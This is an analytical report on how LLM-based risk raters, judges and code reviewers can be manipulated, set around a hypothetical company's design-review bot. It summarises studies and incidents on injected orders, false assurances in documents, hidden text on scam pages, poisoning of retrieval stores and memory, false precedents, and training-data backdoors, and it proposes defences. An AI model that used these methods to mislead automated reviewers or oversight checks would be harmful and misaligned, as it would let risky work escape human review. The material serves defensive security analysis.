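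*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the broadest experiments, which covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. The researchers had a model write deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation, added attack text, and asked other models to judge the results. A judge either scored one answer from 1 to 10 or chose between the poor answer and a good one. The strongest attack, which combined several techniques, succeeded 94.55% of the time against four judges on translation when the judge scored a single answer.

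GPT-5's average attack success rate across seven attacks was 82.82%. This seems to contradict its steady record as a paper reviewer, mostly because of how Li and colleagues define success. They subtract any change in the answer's measured quality from the change in its score, and count the attack as successful if the result is above zero. An attack can therefore succeed without changing the verdict. It can even succeed when the score stays the same, if the added text makes the answer worse.

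The average size of the shift is more useful to Dunmore. For GPT-5 it was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 12 points out of 100. The actual rise in score may have been smaller, because the figure includes the adjustment for quality. With a 12-point drop, the payroll export would score 56 and still go to a reviewer, but any project that would otherwise score between 50 and 61 would escape review.

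Choosing between two answers is a stricter test, since the attack has to change the outcome. The combined attack still made the judges fail to choose the good translation in 51% of comparisons. Success also depended on the task. Across three attacks and four judges, the judges chose wrongly in about 70% of comparisons between text summaries but only 28% to 31% of those in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Presentation doesn't change whether a sum is correct, but the quality of a summary is partly a matter of opinion. The risk of a new project is also partly a matter of opinion, unless the tool breaks it into questions with definite answers.

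Direct orders also remain more effective than the log study suggests. An order to disregard the context shifted the score from gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by an average of 0.86 on the scale from 0 to 1. A company that switches to a cheaper or self-hosted model may reintroduce a weakness that its previous supplier had removed through training.

The wording of the judge's prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. Against an attack that imitated a completed answer, Llama 3.1 8B made no wrong choices with one widely used judging prompt but chose wrongly 73% of the time with another. Mistral 7B chose wrongly 96% of the time with the first prompt and 49% with the second. A prompt's resistance to attacks on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will resist them on another, and Dunmore would need to repeat its tests whenever it changed the prompt or the model.

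Simple labelling helped less here than in the log study. Delimiters around the answer and extra reminders of the judge's task left the attack success rate unchanged or slightly higher. Detectors lowered it but also rejected many legitimate answers. The studies differ in models, tasks and attack texts, so they don't show whether labels help in general, and a team would need to test them in its own tool.

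### Code reviewers and newer models

Evidence on stronger models comes from AI code reviewers, which read a proposed change to a program and its author's description of the change, then recommend approval or rejection. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) keeps a piece of vulnerable code the same and changes only the description. This separates a reviewer that can't find the flaw from one that approves the code because of the description. The same design would suit any tool that rates risk.

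In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) first asked six models to look for vulnerabilities in 497 files and varied how they described the code in the question. GPT-4o mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files when the wording was neutral, but 3.6% when it was told that the relevant kind of vulnerability was absent. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 95.7% to 88.8%.

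GPT-4o mini also flagged 96.8% of the files whose vulnerability developers had already fixed. It was flagging almost every file, and a single misleading sentence was enough to make it flag almost none. Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of the fixed files, but in a sample of those alerts, more than half pointed to other real bugs. The log study also used GPT-4o mini, so the 68% success rate there may reflect a weak judge more than the effect of forged authority in general. The comparison is imperfect because the misleading sentence was in the reviewer's own instructions, which an outsider normally can't edit.

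The researchers then attacked complete review tools. They put 33 known vulnerabilities back into private copies of 20 real software projects and submitted each change to either Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer. When the changes had plain descriptions, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16.

Stock claims that an expert had written the code, or that it was certainly correct, did not help the attacker. In 264 tests, they turned one rejection into an approval, and the tool rejected that same change in all five repeat reviews. Claude Code sometimes treated the claims as a warning sign, and wrote in one review that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments". In another case, a misleading description led it to reject a change that it had approved without one.

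Arguments about the specific change worked far better. An LLM wrote a detailed case for each of the 33 changes, and this alone won approval for 15. The LLM revised the other descriptions after each rejection, and the tools eventually approved 32 of the changes, at less than $2 per revision. One description contained a false mathematical proof that nobody could bypass the access controls, and the reviewer gave that change 10 out of 10 for security. Such arguments resemble false evidence because they misstate what the code does.

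When the researchers repeated each review that had ended in approval five times, Claude Code approved again only 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. But the attacker could test versions on a private copy of the tool and submit only the one that passed. Dunmore's employees can't copy the project bot, but if it shows them the score and lets them resubmit, they can test versions on the bot itself.

Removing the description, the commit message (the author's short note saved with the change) and the code comments made the tools again reject every change except those they had also approved with a plain description. Dunmore can't use this remedy because the design document consists of the author's words. A code reviewer can still judge the code without the author's words, but without the document the project bot has only the company's own records to judge.

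The most recent results are much better for defenders. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, tested reviewers built on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with 159 known vulnerabilities. The attacker had up to five attempts at each. The table gives the results for attacks that changed only the description or the comments.

| Attack text | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
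|---|---|---|
| Description, revised after each rejection | 13 of 159 (8.2%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| Five separate persuasive descriptions | 7 of 159 (4.4%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |
| False security analysis in a code comment, revised after each rejection | 2 of 159 (1.3%) | 2 of 159 (1.3%) |

The revised descriptions follow the method that had beaten Claude Code in all 17 cases a few months earlier. Newer models probably account for part of the drop to 8.2%, but the test conditions also changed. Reviewers in the October study were told to inspect every changed part independently, and they could run the code, which Alexopoulos and colleagues had not allowed. They could therefore check what the code did instead of relying on its author's description. The shorter limit on attempts explains little of the drop, since all 17 earlier successes against Claude Code came within four revisions.

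Even a low success rate matters when a miss is expensive. On Dunmore's figures, four waivers for projects that hide a serious flaw would cancel the savings from 1,000 waivers. Getting those four waivers would take an average of about six attempts at a 68% success rate, 49 at 8.2%, and 320 at 1.3%. Few companies have 320 employees trying to hide a serious flaw, so a strong model could make this kind of attack a minor problem. But rates measured on code reviewers may understate the risk for a tool that can't run anything and relies largely on what people wrote.

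### Attacks on automated reviewers in use

Attackers outside the laboratory have begun to write text for automated reviewers. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that advertised military-style glasses with an invented discount and fake comments. The page also contained text, hidden from visitors, that instructed any AI system checking the ad to approve it, claimed that a compliance team had already checked it, and imitated the output of a validation system. The researchers counted 24 injection attempts on one page, and the attackers had labelled some of them by method in the code.

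One of the article's headings calls the case a "bypass", but Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. The page is evidence that someone thought the attack was worth trying. The attackers may have put so many versions on one page because they could not see which ones worked.

Attempts to get past AI content moderation made up 9.5% of the attacker aims that Unit 42 identified in its web data. The largest group, 28.6%, only tried to make a model produce irrelevant output. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the persuasion methods as social engineering, but that category is too broad for the figure to be strong evidence that attackers now prefer forged authority. It includes a page that simply tells the model to ignore its instructions and print "cabbage" five million times.

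Some malicious emails contain hidden text that neither gives the model orders nor claims authority. Bertiger and Wescott, who work at the email security company Sublime Security, describe two examples. A fake cloud storage notice contained fine print from a genuine Adidas newsletter, and a fake health insurance announcement contained a calm conversation from a romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that enough harmless text would make the whole message look harmless. Sublime's system flagged both, in the first case because of other signals such as brand impersonation and suspicious links.

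Bertiger and Wescott say the familiar kind of injection, which gives an overt order, accounts for "less than 1%", but they don't say of what. They describe only messages that their product caught, and neither their account nor Unit 42's can include attacks that nobody noticed. Both companies also sell protection against these attacks.

Few studies have measured how well harmless padding works. Li and colleagues tried something similar on PAI-Judge, a commercial scoring service from Alibaba Cloud. They added increasing amounts of irrelevant text to one flawed answer, which they had already revised to raise its score. The overall score moved up and down between about 4 and 8 out of 10 as the text grew longer. This single example shows that padding can matter, but not how often. At Dunmore, padding could be a long appendix of routine procedures around one sentence about payroll data. A search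 for suspicious instructions would find nothing, because the appendix would contain none.

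## False claims in design documents and how to check them

A project owner can lower a project's score without giving the model instructions. At Dunmore, an engineer could write in the design document that the payroll export is internal only, or that the security team has already approved it. The project bot should give an internal, approved project a lower score than one that sends salaries to another company. If the statements are false, the bot returns the wrong score even though it assessed the document correctly. A false claim of approval is also forged authority, but Dunmore can check it against a record like any other claim.

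### Orders, lies and outdated documents

When a risky project gets a low score, a reviewer may find an injected instruction in the design document or a deliberate lie about the project. The document may also be honest but out of date. For example, the first version of an export to a vendor may have contained only department totals, and nobody updated the document when the vendor later asked for individual salaries.

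Projects have time to diverge from their design documents before the code is written. Breitenbach and Mishra (2026), in *How Dropbox uses MCP and Dash to close the design-to-code security gap*, matched 79 code changes at Dropbox to the security reviews of their designs. The median delay between the review request and the code change was about five weeks, and the longest was more than 11 months. Dropbox didn't measure how many documents were wrong by the time the code changed, but it traced some security incidents to requirements that reviewers had written down and engineers had never built.

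A filter that looks for instructions can catch an injected command but not a false or outdated statement. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a free filter, targets only text that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, according to its model card. Meta dropped a broader category, for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, because it was "too broad to be useful". Another detector, DataSentinel, gives a model a test instruction along with the text and flags the text if it stops the model from following that instruction. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, point out that this method can't detect a false claim that contains no instruction.

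A better filter wouldn't solve this, because the claim about anonymous totals reads the same whether it is true, false or two months out of date.

### False accounts of malicious programs

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a false statement can change a verdict when the incriminating evidence remains visible. The researchers gave three models structured summaries of the contents of 50 malicious Windows programs and asked them to rate each program benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three, rated 35 of the unaltered programs malicious. The researchers then added a false account of the program's purpose to each file, without changing what the program did, and asked each model to rate each altered program once.

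| Model | Rated benign | Rated anything below malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 (85.7%) | 31 of 35 (88.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 (71.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 (42.9%) |

Direct orders to Gemini changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign. A team that tested its tool only with direct orders would have concluded that the model was safe.

The newer models never rated a program benign, but they often lowered its severity rating, which can move a file down an analyst's queue. The right-hand column may overstate this effect for GPT and Claude, because the 35 programs are those that Gemini had rated malicious, and the other two models may have rated some of them lower even without the false account. When GPT kept a malicious verdict, its stated confidence still fell by an average of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.019 for Claude.

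The effect was smaller on 40 malicious Linux programs. Gemini classified 16 of them as benign, while GPT rated one below malicious and Claude rated three below malicious. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the false account explained the rest of the evidence. This is a problem for Dunmore because a project owner knows the project well enough to write an explanation that fits the evidence.

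Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton in which code comments claiming a prior audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that stock claims failed against code reviewers, while arguments about the specific change succeeded. A generic claim of approval may therefore be less dangerous than a detailed and plausible description of the system.

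Choi and colleagues also tested a more sceptical prompt, which told Gemini that an attacker controlled the text inside the program and that Gemini should verify any claims this text made about the program. In a fresh comparison, benign verdicts fell from 29 of 35 to 15 of 35. The model still lacked verified facts to check the claims against, such as the result of a signature check. The researchers propose supplying such facts in a separate field that marks each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted, but they did not test this.

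### Models check alarms but accept assurances

Tests on code audits help explain why a sceptical prompt isn't enough. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find vulnerabilities in short functions and attached notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

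False assurances made several models miss vulnerabilities that they found when the notes on the same code were true, lowering detection by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to look for the check, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking, but their study doesn't prove this. A project owner who wants a waiver will mostly write assurances.

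In a separate call, the researchers asked the same model only to compare each claim with the code, and it refuted 76% of the false assurances. The ordinary audit therefore failed mainly because the model did not check the claims against the code.

Instructions in the audit prompt did not reliably make models check the assurances. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions but by only about 8 points on new ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Adding the results of the separate check to the audit prompt worked better. On new functions, it raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false, without lowering it when they were true. A second model, qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

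The auditing model's input also mattered. In development tests, listing the refuted claims as contradicted by the code helped more than silently deleting them. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found a similar effect in an unrelated paper also titled *ALIBI*. Telling models to distrust unverifiable safety claims helped little, but removing the claims before the model read the code kept attack success below 3%. Dunmore can't remove every assurance from a design document without discarding much of its content, so it has to check which ones are true.

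### The checking procedure

The procedure has four steps.

1. Extract every claim that lowers the project's risk, and restate it as something a record could settle.
2. Name the trusted record that could confirm it. This might be the asset inventory (the company's list of its systems), the network configuration, the code, the data classification (labels for how sensitive each dataset is) or a signed approval.
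3. Look up the record and mark the claim as confirmed, contradicted or unproved.
4. Give the project no credit for a claim until a record confirms it, and show the risk rater and any human reviewer which claims failed and why.

The tool doesn't need to check claims that make a project look riskier. If an engineer writes that a data export contains salaries, the tool can accept that, since few people exaggerate the danger of their own project.

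A record is only useful for checking a design document if the project owner can't change it. Many companies ask teams to fill in their own inventory entries and data labels, so an owner who lies in the document can repeat the lie in those records. Records also go out of date, so the bot needs the date of each one. A missing entry doesn't confirm a claim, because a service with no public address in the inventory may be internal, or nobody may have registered the address.

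Suppose that Dunmore's engineers have built a prototype of the payroll export, and that the design document contains five claims that lower its risk.

| Claim in the document | Trusted record | What the bot finds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is internal only | Network configuration | Outsiders can't connect, but the service can send data to the vendor | Contradicted |
| The export contains only anonymous totals | Code and data classification | The prototype exports names and salaries, which Dunmore classes as confidential | Contradicted |
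| The security team approved this design in March | Signed approval | The approval covers an earlier version with no outside vendor | Contradicted |
| The job encrypts each file before sending it | Code | Nobody has written this part yet | Unproved |
| The vendor passed a security review last year | Review record | It passed, for a survey tool that held no payroll data | Confirmed |

The claim "internal only" needs restating because it could mean that outsiders can't reach the service or that the data stays inside the company. The network configuration confirms the first meaning but contradicts the second, and this project is risky because data leaves Dunmore.

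If the bot believed all five claims, it might score the export at 35 and waive the review. If it gives no credit for the four that failed, the score returns to about 68 and the project goes to a reviewer. The bot doesn't have to decide whether the engineer lied. The approval from March suggests that the document was honest but nobody updated it, and asking the engineer would probably settle the question. The reviewer needs the specific finding because they can't tell which claims to check from a general warning that "some claims could not be verified".

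### What claim checking can miss

The claim about the vendor is true but could still mislead the bot, because a review of a survey tool is poor evidence about a payroll export. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) reports attacks that used only statements the source material supported. When a model audited attacks that had already produced wrong answers, the added statement passed a check against the source and the model failed to identify it as the addition in 90.9% of the cybersecurity cases and 83.1% of the medical ones. Dunmore's bot therefore has to check whether a confirmed claim applies to this project, this data and this version of the design, which is partly a judgement that a model can get wrong.

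Omissions are even harder to check, because an engineer who leaves out a connection to another system has made no claim to extract. Dunmore can partly solve this by starting from a fixed list of questions: what data the project reads, where it sends the data, and who can connect to it. If neither the document nor a record answers a question, the answer is unproved.

The check is sometimes wrong. In Liu and Gao's test of deepseek-chat, the separate call wrongly confirmed 10% of false assurances and marked 14% unclear. Under Dunmore's rule, an unclear claim earns no credit, so 90% of the false assurances would fail. About 10% of true assurances would also fail, because the model refuted 2% and marked 8% unclear. If a document contained five false claims and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Ordinary code should therefore do the lookup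 wherever possible, as it can for a network rule or a signed approval. A model that checks a claim by reading source code also reads the project engineers' comments, which could mislead it.

Running a second model over the same document is not enough to check its claims. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) describes an optional second pass in which a model judges whether the evidence supports each claim. Choi cautions that this pass provides no independent validation. The model is given the same material and may repeat the same mistake.

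*MARS* also gives a reason not to calculate the whole score from a list of claims. Choi had six models rate 1,195 programs, either directly or by listing claims that fixed rules then scored. The direct verdicts were more accurate for every model, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. Scoring from claims made each verdict easier to inspect, but it lost information or weighed it badly. The study used one set of categories and weights, so other rules might do better. For now, Dunmore has better reason to give the checked claims to its risk rater than to replace the rater with a sum.

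The savings depend on the quality of the company's records. If Dunmore's inventory is incomplete, many honest teams will make claims that can't be verified, and their projects will go to human review at $2,000 each. Improving the records used to check the most common claims may help more than making the model stricter.

### Systems that do not exist yet

Design review usually happens before engineers build the system, so many claims, such as "The export will encrypt each file", are promises with no record to check them against. A tool that treats every promise as false would send almost every new project to a reviewer, but accepting promises as facts would let anyone get a waiver by making enough of them.

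Dunmore can instead make the approval conditional. The bot lists each promise that the low score depends on and the record that will show whether it was kept. The waiver takes effect only when those records confirm the promises. Just before launch, ordinary code checks that the job encrypts its files, reads only the permitted tables and connects only to the vendor's address. If a condition fails, Dunmore holds the launch and opens a review ticket. A promise to "follow best practice" can't serve as a condition because no record could confirm it.

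The launch check has to find the right approval, which can be difficult. Breitenbach and Mishra examined 150 Dropbox design reviews and found that only 12% of the related code changes linked back to the review. Searching by meaning instead of exact words connected 80% of the reviews to their code. Instead of relying on engineers' memories or on search alone, Dunmore can make the software that releases new code require an approval number, so that a project without one can't launch.

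Dropbox now has a model compare code changes with the earlier security requirements during code review. It plans to make most findings advisory and escalate only confirmed gaps, because engineers learn to ignore a tool that raises false alarms. Dunmore has a stronger reason to block code changes, because no person has looked at the projects its bot waived, whereas security engineers had already reviewed the designs at Dropbox. Dunmore can limit delays by blocking only changes that break a condition the waiver depended on.

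Dropbox's teams filed about 15% of their design reviews after building the code. For these projects, Dunmore can check the claims against the code immediately, so it doesn't need to rely on promises.

Some promises cannot be checked even at launch. A contract can show that the vendor agreed to delete payroll data after 30 days, but not that it will. For sensitive data, a person should decide whether the contract is enough, and a minimum score can ensure that this person sees the project. Other conditions can fail later, for example if an engineer opens the export to a second vendor a week after launch. Dunmore therefore needs to repeat the checks whenever the code, network rules or data classification changes, and withdraw the waiver if a condition no longer holds.

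## Poisoned knowledge bases, memories and past decisions

Besides the design document, Dunmore's project bot relies on stored text that nobody checks during a review, such as wiki pages and past decisions. An attacker who plants one poisoned entry there can affect many other teams' projects. The entry may have no effect for months, just as the planted message in the Slack AI case had no effect until the victim asked the right question. When the entry does lower a score, a reviewer will find nothing wrong in the design document.

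A tool like Dunmore's can draw on six stores. Two of them shape the model itself: the huge collection of text a developer uses to train the base model, and the smaller set of examples a company may use to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job).

| Store | Who can write to it | How the damage would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki pages and policies | Often every employee | Low scores on the subject of one page |
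| Long-term memory | The tool itself, from any text it reads | Odd behaviour that nothing in the current document explains |
| Past reviews used as precedents | Reviewers, and the tool if it saves its own waivers | Falling scores for one kind of project |
| Analysts' corrections | Analysts, and project owners who persuade them | Scores that drift after each update |
| Fine-tuning data | Whoever writes, labels or collects the examples | Wrong scores only for documents with a certain word or style |
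| The base model's training data | Anyone who publishes on the web | The same, at every company that uses the model |

### Wiki pages and policies

Many tools search a store and add the results to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a wrong answer for each test question and added five false texts per question to a knowledge base of about 2.68 million passages. The model gave the chosen answer 97% of the time, although the attackers could neither read the knowledge base nor query the model. The size of the store offered little protection because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns. A planted text has to rank high enough for the search to return it, and then has to lead the model to the wrong answer.

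The attack needed several texts per question because it works only when the false texts outnumber the correct ones among the search results, according to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested the harder case of a single false document, using GPT-5-mini and 921 factual questions. A plain version of the document only stated the wrong answer, as an outdated wiki page might. Korn designed a crafted version to rank high in the search and to claim that other sources were out of date. The table shows how often each version succeeded when it reached a system that had answered the question correctly without it.

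| System | Crafted document | Plain false document |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agent that can search again | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Ten agents that debate, one per document | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Model that works through about 2,600 passages in parts | 24.4% | 16.1% |

Letting the model search again roughly halved the success of the crafted document. The system that read about 2,600 passages did best, but Korn could not tell whether this was because of its method or because the false document was competing with more passages. The debating agents gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without an attack.

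An altered policy page at Dunmore could be more dangerous than these results suggest. Korn's passages came from Wikipedia, which often supports a correct answer in several places, but a company may have only one page on sharing payroll data. If someone replaces the correct text on that page, a second search finds nothing to contradict the false version. But a risk score depends on more than one document, whereas each of Korn's questions had a short factual answer, so a false page may lower the payroll export's score without getting it below 50.

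Filters can remove some planted texts before the model reads them. *TRIS* (2026) reports that a layered filter cut attack success on three sets of questions from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%. An attacker who reworded the texts to get past one layer still succeeded 32% of the time on the first set. An extra consistency check lowered that to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds to each query, a delay that would matter little in a design review.

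### Long-term memory

Some tools keep notes from one session to the next. The model usually writes these notes itself, from conversations and documents that may include untrusted text.

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, demonstrates an attack on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running LLM agents. The assistant summarised each session when it ended and read the summary as part of its instructions in later sessions. The researchers hid text in a web page and had a user ask the assistant to read the page. The assistant's reply looked normal, but its summary contained the researchers' instructions. In a later session, the assistant followed them and sent the user's conversation history to an outside server. Developers can set the service to keep memories for up to 365 days.

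The researchers had left Amazon's optional filter, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that the filter's policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection, but the demonstration didn't test that claim. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack could harm only one person. In a security tool with one memory for the whole company, the same attack could harm more than one person.

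Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often such attacks succeed at each stage. They tried to make an assistant store false memories about its user by adding text to documents such as legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories meant to change its later actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. The researchers then placed false memories in the assistants' stores and began new sessions. When the new task was on a related subject, the system retrieved the false memory 94% to 98% of the time, compared with 13% to 18% for unrelated tasks. Once retrieved for a related task, the memory changed what the assistant did in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

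Sonnet had the lowest rate at that last stage too, but 60% is still high for a model that had refused to store most of the same memories. Models seem less likely to reject poisoned content in their own notes than in a document, so it is best to stop the attack before the tool stores anything. Warnings in the prompt helped, though not reliably. The best set of warnings cut GPT-5.5's storage rate to 2.0%, and an attack revised to get around them raised it only to 7.0%. On Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, the revised attack raised the rate from 2.5% to 37.5%.

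A memory can also outlast the entry that created it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by planting one text early in a series of tasks, some of them in Slack. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the text led to the attacker's chosen action in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the series, depending on the memory system. After an LLM revised the text for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

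When an agent acted on the planted text, the memory system could record that action as a new memory. In a system called A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved the revised text also retrieved at least one memory created this way. These memories would have remained even if the original entry had been deleted.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. When the researchers first loaded about 50 sessions of harmless conversation and mixed several subjects, the attacker's action appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But in the most vulnerable system, it appeared at least once in 45% of the task series. The 45% figure matters more for Dunmore, because a single wrong waiver can let a serious flaw through.

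### Past decisions as precedents

A risk rater's prompt can include a few similar past projects with their ratings. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) notes that similar examples can make a model's classifications more accurate, but describes mixed evidence on the effect of false labels. Random labels had little effect in some tests, while in others models learned the wrong pattern from the examples and lost accuracy.

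A few false examples in a prompt seldom override what a model learned in training. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to reverse its labels for the tone of financial news than to adopt a persona. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models can't reverse such labels.

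The reversed labels in those experiments contradicted the meaning of words like "positive", which a model has learned from a vast amount of text. A false precedent at Dunmore leaves the meaning of "low risk" alone and suggests only that the company treats payroll exports as low risk, which the model can't know from its training. One false precedent may therefore have more influence than one reversed label did, although none of these experiments measured that.

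Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested a closer case by giving two AI agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, invented records of past tasks that had supposedly gone well. Both agents ran on the same model. OpenClaw stored 32% of the false records, and 12% of those affected a later task. Hermes stored 73%, and 35% of those affected a later task. Overall, about 4% of attempts succeeded against OpenClaw and 26% against Hermes. Hermes saves memories more freely and loads them into every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search.

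Prompt injection detectors often miss poisoned records that contain no commands. The best of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experience.

An attacker may not need access to the store. If Dunmore's bot saves its own waivers as precedents, every successful attack on a design document adds a false "low risk" label that helps the next similar project. Suppose this has happened 20 times. Dunmore has 2,000 past decisions, 40 of which concern exports of employee data to vendors, and all 20 false labels are among those 40. The bot retrieves five precedents for each new project.

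| | All past decisions | Exports of employee data |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the store | 2,000 | 40 |
| False "low risk" labels | 20 (1%) | 20 (50%) |
| Chance that most of five random precedents are false | About 1 in 120,000 | 50% |
| Chance that checking five random decisions finds a false label | 5% | 98% |

The right-hand column applies to the payroll export because the bot looks for similar projects instead of drawing from the whole store. The real chance could be worse than 50% if the false entries resemble the new project more closely than the true ones.

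A random audit of 100 decisions from the whole store would have a 36% chance of missing every false label. If Dunmore's decisions fell into 50 equal groups, auditing five from each would take 250 checks but would almost certainly expose this attack. The same audit would expose a smaller attack, with five false labels in a group of 40, only about half the time.

### Corrections from analysts

When an analyst changes a score, the tool may save the correction as an example or use it in later training. Project owners influence these corrections when they appeal a score. A team that persuades a busy analyst to lower one score may also lower the scores of similar projects later. An analyst who accepts a low score without reading the document does similar damage, because the tool records the model's score as if a person had checked it.

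If the tool retrieves a saved correction for a similar project, the correction has about as much influence as a precedent. If the correction is used for retraining, it is one example among many, unless the system generates more examples like it. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes attacks on a system that uses an LLM to generate many variations of a reported attack, then retrains a safety filter on them. The researchers planted instructions in the reports that made the LLM write harmless prompts, which the system then labelled unsafe. A small number of poisoned reports taught the filter to block harmless prompts because of their format, their subject or a name they contained.

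A similar attack on Dunmore could make the bot rate every project that uses a common document template as risky. This wouldn't cause any skipped reviews at first, but reviewers would spend their time on false alarms. The company might then raise its cut-off to reduce the load, which would let riskier projects through without review.

### Fine-tuning data

Poisoned training examples can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a particular writing style. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that score text from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 100,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and compared attackers with different degrees of control over the data. The table shows the average score for text that contained a rare trigger word.

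| What the attacker controls | Score without the backdoor | Score with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| The text of some examples | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Their text and labels | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Their text and labels, and which examples to poison | 1.5 | 4.9 |

An engineer whose design documents end up in the training set controls the text but not the labels. An attacker in that position gained one point by using a rare word as the trigger and nothing by using either of two subtler triggers, style and sentence structure. Someone who also assigns the labels is far more dangerous, so Dunmore should protect the labels more strictly than the documents.

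With full control, poisoning 1% of the examples raised the score from 1.4 to 4.6. But 1% of 100,000 examples is 1,000, while 1% of Dunmore's 2,000 decisions is 20. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned another small model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and found that whether a backdoor took hold depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of clean data. Twenty false decisions could therefore be too few to plant a backdoor through fine-tuning, though they would do serious damage as precedents.

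Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a backdoor. Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training data for a small safety filter. Its accuracy on normal inputs stayed at 93%, but the share of unsafe inputs it passed as safe rose from 45% to 83% when they contained the trigger.

### The base model's training data

Souly and colleagues, from a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, mainly studied the first stage of training, when a model learns from text collected largely from the web. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. This contradicted the earlier assumption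 that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models hard to poison.

The finding matters to model developers, but it is weak evidence that someone could make a commercial model underrate payroll exports. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and lowering a risk score believably may take more examples. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor. An attacker would also have to publish the documents long before Dunmore chose its model and hope the developer collected them.

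Dunmore can't inspect this data. It could score the same projects with models from two developers and look into large differences, although both developers may have trained on the same web pages. Dunmore's wiki and past decisions deserve attention first, because employees can change them and a single entry can take effect the same afternoon.

### Keeping false entries out

The easiest defence is to restrict who can edit the sources the bot relies on. Dunmore's bot should take policies from a space that only the security team can edit, instead of searching the whole wiki. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* includes a useful question for this step: "How are data and knowledge sources validated?" The bot's account should not have permission to change policies or precedents. If the bot needs a memory, it should save only a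 few defined kinds of fact. Dash and colleagues tested two agents with false facts that contained no instructions. OpenClaw stored 8% of them, and Hermes stored 65%.

Next, Dunmore should admit a decision as a precedent only if a named reviewer from outside the project's team has examined the project and signed off on the decision. This rule excludes the bot's own waivers and so breaks the loop that produced the 20 false labels. However, reviewers normally see only projects that score 50 or above, so the store would contain few examples of projects that really are low risk, and the bot might start to score everything too high. To correct this, reviewers can examine a random sample of waived projects and add those decisions to the store.

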